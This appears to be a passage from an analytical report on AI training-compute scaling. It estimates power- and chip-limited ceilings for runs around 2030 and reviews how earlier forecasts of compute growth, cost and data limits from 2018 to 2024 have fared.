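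The updated power ceiling for a six-month run is about 4e29 to 5.5e29 FLOP, two to three times the 2024 central figure, with a full range of 1.5e29 to 9e29. For a two-month run, the ceiling is a third as high, about 1.3e29 to 1.8e29 FLOP. The full range for the six-month run is much narrower than Epoch's 2e28 to 2e30 because only the amount of power varies, while Epoch also varied run length, the developer's share and other inputs.

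The 425 W figure is still a fair average because two errors in it roughly cancel. It assumes that the run uses only chips with 2030 efficiency, but a developer gathering 13 GW or more would have to include less efficient chips from 2028 and 2029. It also overstates the power that the best chips of 2030 would need, which is only about 225 W if efficiency keeps improving 40% a year. At that rate, chips two years older would need about 440 W.

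The chip formula starts from the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and adds later sales, which grow at a given rate. One run again gets 26% of the total.

| Growth in computing power sold per year | World stock at the end of 2029 | One run's share | Six-month run | Power needed at 425 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 inputs (2.3-fold from 2 million in 2024) | 230 million | 60 million | 8e29 FLOP | 25 GW |
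| 1.5-fold | 170 million | 43 million | 5e29 FLOP | 18 GW |
| 1.9-fold | 330 million | 85 million | 1.1e30 FLOP | 36 GW |
| 2.3-fold | 590 million | 154 million | 1.9e30 FLOP | 65 GW |
| 2.5-fold | 780 million | 203 million | 2.6e30 FLOP | 86 GW |

With sales growth between 1.9-fold and 2.5-fold, chip supply would allow a training run of at most about 1e30 to 2.6e30 FLOP, which is 1.4 to 3.4 times the result of the same calculation with the 2024 inputs. The lithography limit makes the lower half of that range more likely. Even if sales growth dropped to 1.5-fold from 2026 on, far below any rate measured so far, there would be enough chips for a run of 5e29 FLOP.

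A training run would still hit the power limit first. In every chip scenario above 1.5-fold growth, a run using 26% of the world's chips would need more power than would be available under EPRI's high scenario. The forecasts for chips and power also conflict, so either the power forecasts are too low or chip sales will slow well before 2030. AI capacity worldwide was about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves 40%, capacity would pass 300 GW by the end of 2029, and if half of that were in the US, it would exceed EPRI's high scenario. With 1.9-fold growth, the total would be roughly 160 GW, and half of that would fall between EPRI's medium and high scenarios.

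All of these ceilings are still based on the 26% share. Epoch assumed that a developer would have 33% of the world's working chips, but OpenAI had 11% in late 2025. At that share, each ceiling would be a third as high, and the power ceiling for a six-month run would be 1.3e29 to 1.8e29 FLOP, slightly below the 2024 figure.

With Epoch's 2024 inputs, the trend reaches the power ceiling around the end of 2030. Raising the ceiling two- to threefold delays this by only about a year.

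## How earlier forecasts of scaling limits have fared

People have been forecasting the growth of training compute since at least 2018, and several of the dates they forecast for have now passed. Some forecasters extended the trend at the time, and others argued that money, chips or data would soon end it. Checking their forecasts requires estimates of how much compute past runs used. Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI, and they can be off by several times.

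### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's "AI and Compute", published in May 2018, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about tenfold growth a year. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled only about every two years.

OpenAI fitted the steep line to about 15 systems. It counted the operations directly when a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise estimated them from the chips and the training time, usually assuming 33% utilization. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier at the start of the line, the two methods agreed to within 10%. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is good enough to measure a 300,000-fold increase.

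The growth was hard to sustain because it came from using more GPUs at once. Most runs used one to eight GPUs until 2014 and 10 to 100 until 2016, and then researchers found ways to use many more. Developers can go from a few chips to thousands only once, and they could easily afford to because even the largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought the trend could last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected it to last five more years.

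OpenAI's trend ended almost at once. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in OpenAI's data, took about 1.6e23 FLOP in 2017. GPT-3 took 3.1e23 in 2020, only about twice as much after nearly three years. By 2021 a forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had stopped around the time OpenAI published it. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) used more than a hundred models and estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning. That is fourfold growth a year, close to the four- to fivefold that Epoch AI still measures.

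If the tenfold annual growth of the 2018 trend had continued, the largest training run would have passed 2e29 FLOP in about February 2025. Growth was fourfold a year, and Grok-3, released that month, used roughly 4e26 FLOP.

### How long anyone could pay for it

In July 2018 Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long such growth would be affordable. The largest run was growing tenfold in just under a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey inverts one of the rates by mistake. The correct figures are 1.05 to 1.3 years, which shortens his dates by less than a tenth.) He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run, and set two ceilings:

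- **$20 billion for a company**, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would get there in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- **$200 billion for the US government**, or 1% of GDP, about the share it spent on the Manhattan Project. The trend would get there in 5 to 6 years.

Specialized chips that made computing 1,000 times cheaper would add another three or four years. So the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, until between 2022 and 2028. AI Impacts, the research project that published his post, cited this argument when it warned readers not to take OpenAI's data as a sign that far more capable systems were close.

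Carey was right that the trend in training compute couldn't last. It ended before any of the dates he gave as upper bounds, but not because companies reached the limits of their budgets. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million, thousands of times less than he thought a company could spend.

Four years later, Lohn and Musser (2022) made a similar argument in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They treated OpenAI's trend line as still roughly valid and named three limits: cost, chip supply, and the difficulty of coordinating many processors.

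Lohn and Musser estimated cost from the price of renting Google's chips, about $450 for 8.6e19 FLOP. At that price, the largest run on the trend line would cost about $450 billion by October 2024, or 2.2% of US GDP, the share they gave for the Apollo program's annual spending. By June 2026 it would cost more than US GDP. If the price of computing halved every two years, that would happen only 11 months later. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

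Lohn and Musser's chip estimate was much rougher. Nvidia earned 37% of its revenue from data centers, so they assumed that 37% of the GPUs it sold went there, although data center GPUs cost far more than gaming ones. That gave 35 million AI chips a year for all makers. In 2024, when demand was far higher, Nvidia expected to ship up to 2 million H100s. They knew their figure was too high but noted that a tenfold error would move the limit only from December 2025 to December 2026.

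Lohn and Musser thought that managing the traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Their example was Megatron-Turing, a model with 530 billion parameters that Nvidia and Microsoft trained on 4,480 GPUs. Each copy of the model was so big that it took up 280 of them. Engineers dealt with this problem faster than Lohn and Musser expected. They had described a model with 100 trillion parameters that would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they thought a national government could afford. Their inputs imply about 4e26 FLOP, roughly what xAI, a private company, used on Grok-3 three years later.

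Lohn and Musser were right that the compute trend OpenAI had described would not last, but it had already ended. They expected compute to matter less from then on, and progress to come more from better algorithms and narrower applications. As evidence of a slowdown, they noted that GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted. They also thought OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products, which might explain why GPT-4 was taking so long. GPT-4 came out 14 months after their paper and used about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3. Between the two models' releases, the compute used in the largest training run grew about 4.5-fold a year, a little faster than the long-run average. CSET's later page, *How important is compute to the future of AI*, still describes growth in the computing needs of the largest models as slowing down.

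Both cost arguments give very different dates with a more accurate growth rate. If runs grow fourfold a year from AlphaGo Zero, Carey's method puts the $200 billion limit between late 2026 and late 2030. Lohn and Musser's method, starting from GPT-3, puts a $450 billion run in 2029 or 2030. Both methods were reasonable, and the error came from the growth trends they used.

### Cotra's forecast of spending

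In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to train an AI powerful enough to transform the economy. Her report included a forecast of spending on the largest training run. She expected it to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years until 2040, with an eventual ceiling of about 1% of the largest country's GDP. She based the forecast on what a large technology company could pay from its cash and capacity to borrow, not on past spending trends, and assumed that the final run would account for a tenth to a half of the project's total cost.

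Cotra's figures for the early years were too high, at least for publicly known runs. She thought someone would probably finish an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Lohn and Musser estimated that training a trillion-parameter model, which would have taken more compute than any model released by then, would cost about $19 million. In 2022, after technology stocks fell, Cotra became less confident in her $1 billion forecast.

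The 2025 figure has held up better. Training Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP, which would cost $350 million to $700 million at $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, the rental price used earlier for Anthropic's runs. That is a third to two-thirds of what she forecast. Her ratio of project spending to final-run spending also fits Denain and Wu's later finding that final runs took 10% to 23% of research spending at three companies.

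A group of forecasters did much worse despite having more recent information. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, for experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, with spending doubling only every 8.4 years after that. According to Epoch AI's estimates, a developer had already spent more than $35 million on a run by 2023.

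Many of the low forecasts came from multiplying the cost at the time by a modest factor. Some teams argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, that rapid growth couldn't last (one team cited a post on AI Impacts), that a shortage of data would keep language models small, and that companies had been spending for status. Those with higher forecasts started from what companies and governments could afford, as Cotra had. About 30 superforecasters answered the question, so the median doesn't reflect just one person's careless guess.

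Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses John Crox's comparison, based on Epoch's data, to conclude that Cotra was close on both spending and the price of computing. She did not account for training runs getting longer, so the largest runs grew somewhat faster than she assumed. Her bigger mistake was expecting algorithms to get about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured rate is closer to 200%. She had written that she spent the least time on that part of the model, and she based it mainly on one paper about image classifiers. That estimate alone was enough to put her median date for transformative AI at 2050. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model, it gave 2030.

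Her inputs also imply a figure for 2030, which she didn't forecast separately. At her price, $1 billion would have bought about 4e27 FLOP in 2025, nearly eight times Grok 4. With spending doubling every two years and prices halving every two and a half, the largest run would reach about 9e28 FLOP five years later, almost exactly what Epoch AI projected in 2025. The agreement is partly luck, since her 2025 figure was much too high and she then assumed growth of only 1.9-fold a year.

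### Epoch's 2022 projection

In *Projecting compute trends*, Epoch AI assumed that the fast trend would eventually give way to the slower growth that preceded it, which was close to Moore's law. To estimate when, it repeated Carey's calculation with a doubling time of six months instead of 3.5. By this estimate, the trend could last about 8, 12 or 18 years from 2022, depending on how fast computing got cheaper. Epoch weighted these cases 75%, 20% and 5%, then simulated 10,000 paths in which growth slowed gradually around those dates.

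| Year | Median projection | Range | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8e25 FLOP | 2e25 to 1.4e26 | Grok-3 at about 4e26, Grok 4 at about 5e26 |
| 2030 | 5e28 FLOP | 5e26 to 3e29 | |

The projection for 2025 was too low. Grok 4's training compute was about six times the median and more than three times the top of the range. However, the largest run Epoch had estimated by the start of that year was Gemini Ultra, at 5e25 FLOP, which is well inside the range. Grok-3 came out only weeks later. The result also depends on Grok 4's training compute, which xAI has not disclosed. If it was about 1e26 FLOP, as some estimates suggest, it falls inside the range too.

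Epoch's 2022 projection for 2030 has a median of half the 1e29 in its latest projection, and its range includes both 1e29 and 2e29. The bottom of the range is about the compute used to train Grok 4, so the outcome would be about at the edge of the range even if nobody trained anything larger for the rest of the decade. Epoch called these figures projections of past trends, not predictions, and said it didn't expect them to be especially accurate.

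### Running out of text

In 2022, Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up the stock of high-quality training text before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In 2024 it revised the forecast, projecting that training datasets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

Epoch raised its estimate of how much text was worth using, while the growth in dataset size had not slowed. In 2022 it had estimated the stock of high-quality data at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text, which is far more plentiful, could train models at least as well as curated text, and that a model can learn from several passes through the same data. Together these findings made the usable stock at least ten times larger.

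The largest known training datasets in 2024 had 15 trillion tokens, more than the 2022 estimate of all high-quality text. In 2025 Alibaba said it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as the previous generation. Developers have also moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning, which needs less human text per FLOP. The 2022 forecast was therefore wrong about the limit on scaling, even though datasets grew about as fast as it assumed.

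It is too early to judge the revised dates, because the period they cover has only just begun. At the growth rate Epoch measured, datasets would pass 100 trillion tokens in 2026, but no developer is known to have used that much. Leading developers have stopped publishing dataset sizes, so the public might not find out when one does.

### The 2024 path after two years

Epoch AI's 2024 report includes a growth path for the largest training run as well as a ceiling. Starting from Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and growing 4.1-fold a year, the largest run would have been about 1.6e26 FLOP a year later. Grok 4 was three times as large, so the path looked too low in mid-2025. The path reaches 1.2e27 FLOP by the end of 2026. If Grok 4 is still the record then, the largest known run will be less than half that size.

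Most of the inputs to Epoch's ceiling have proved too low, but the 26% of capacity it allotted to a single run was too high. The report's main claim, that a 2e29 FLOP run would be feasible by 2030, seems at least as likely to be right as it did in 2024. Two years of data aren't enough to tell whether anyone will carry out such a run.

### The scores

| Forecast | Date | Predicted limit or path | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
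|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2018 | Tenfold growth a year could continue for several years | Growth fell to about fourfold almost immediately | Wrong |
| Carey | 2018 | That trend can last 3.5 to 10 years at most | It ended sooner, at costs far below his ceilings | Right, but for a different reason |
| Cotra | 2020 | $1 billion run by 2025, then doubling every two years | Grok 4 at roughly $350 million to $700 million | Nearly right for 2025, too early to say for later years |
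| Lohn and Musser | 2022 | The 2018 trend breaks well before 2026, and compute growth slows | The trend had already broken, and fourfold growth continued until 2025 | Right on the trend, wrong on what would follow |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | $35 million run by the end of 2024 | A developer passed this by 2023 | Wrong, too low |
| Epoch AI, compute | 2022 | 8e25 FLOP in 2025, 5e28 in 2030 | About 5e26 in 2025 | Too low for 2025, too early to say for 2030 |
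| Epoch AI, text | 2022 | High-quality text runs out before 2026 | Datasets passed the estimated stock and kept growing | Wrong, too early |
| Epoch AI, text | 2024 | Public text fully used between 2026 and 2032 | Largest known datasets are still several times smaller | Too early to say |
| Epoch AI, path | 2024 | About fourfold growth a year to 2e29 in 2030 | Ahead of the path in 2025, behind it in late 2026 | Too early to say |

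### Using the record to judge 2030

Most arguments that some bottleneck would soon hold back scaling have been premature. Lohn and Musser, the superforecasters and Epoch, in its first text forecast, all expected a slowdown that didn't happen when predicted. These limits rose as companies went from spending a few million dollars on a run to spending hundreds of millions, engineers learned to coordinate more processors, and researchers used text that the forecasters had left out. Carey's argument has held up because he set an upper bound and left plenty of room below it.

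The mistakes of the 2018 and 2022 forecasters are weak evidence against a forecast today that power or money will hold back the largest run around 2030, because today's forecast puts the limit much closer to current spending than theirs did to spending at the time. Carey's ceiling for a company was 2,000 times the cost of the largest run, enough for five and a half years of fourfold growth. Even with the updated power forecasts, Epoch's ceiling is only two to three times its trend for 2030, which is less than a year of growth.

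The earlier forecasters also tended to name the wrong bottleneck. None of those writing before 2024 treated electricity as a limit on the size of a run. Lohn and Musser mention it only in an endnote about carbon emissions, which they thought were small. Two years later Epoch AI ranked power first. No one forecast the main reasons for the lull since Grok 4, which were cheap gains from post-training, competition from paying customers for the same chips, and companies pausing their own models. OpenAI came closest in 2018 when it noted that most neural network computing already went to inference. Current lists of bottlenecks may also omit whatever limits runs in 2030.

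Other limits haven't been tested. Leading runs, for example, have stayed well short of Epoch's cap on run length. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* suggests that developers mainly worry about losing attention and market share by releasing late, but it still predicts that a limit of about a year will roughly hold.

OpenAI's trend line is the clearest case of a short trend overshooting. It covered six years, and much of its growth came from developers catching up with hardware that already existed. The same thing seems to have happened recently with reinforcement learning, which by one estimate could grow tenfold every four months while it was still a small part of training. Epoch's fourfold annual trend is better supported, because it rests on many more models and has now lasted about 15 years. In 2024 Epoch noted that this growth was faster than the peak growth of mobile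 phone adoption (twofold a year from 1980 to 1987), solar installation (1.5-fold from 2001 to 2010) or human genome sequencing (3.3-fold from 2008 to 2015). The comparison can also be a reason to doubt that the trend will continue, since those periods of rapid growth lasted less than a decade.

Even a long trend depends on its start and end points. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew only 2.8-fold a year, because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time. Continuing at that rate from Grok 4 gives about 1.5e29 FLOP at the end of 2030. But if Grok 4 still holds the record at the end of 2026, a year and a half after its release, the growth rate since AlphaGo Zero drops to 2.4-fold a year. Continuing at that rate from then gives 1.7e28 FLOP, about a ninth as much.

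Earlier lulls in the growth of the largest training runs have ended. After AlphaGo Zero, the record for training compute barely moved for nearly three years, and in early 2022 GPT-4's late arrival looked like evidence of a slowdown. A forecast lowered then would have been wrong within 14 months. The current lull has so far lasted about half as long as the one after AlphaGo Zero, so it doesn't yet show that the trend has broken. One important difference is that developers now have far more chips than a record run would need and are choosing to use them for other things.

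Nine forecasts are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Lohn and Musser used OpenAI's trend line. Epoch reused Carey's method, wrote four of the nine forecasts, and supplied most of the figures used to judge the full set. The sample also includes only forecasts that people still cite, so it probably omits many that were worse or simply dull. Some of the verdicts depend on Grok 4's training compute, which is uncertain. If Grok 4 took 1e26 FLOP, Epoch's 2022 projection was right for 2025, and Cotra's $1 billion was 7 to 14 times too high.

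Past forecasts are a better guide to the size of errors than to their direction. Excluding OpenAI's line, the forecasts of the largest run in 2025 missed by a factor of about six on the low side (Epoch's median, made three years ahead) and eight on the high side (Cotra's inputs, with the prices she updated in 2022). Epoch made its 1e29 FLOP projection for 2030 five years ahead. An eightfold error in either direction would put that year's largest run between about 1e28 and 8e29 FLOP.
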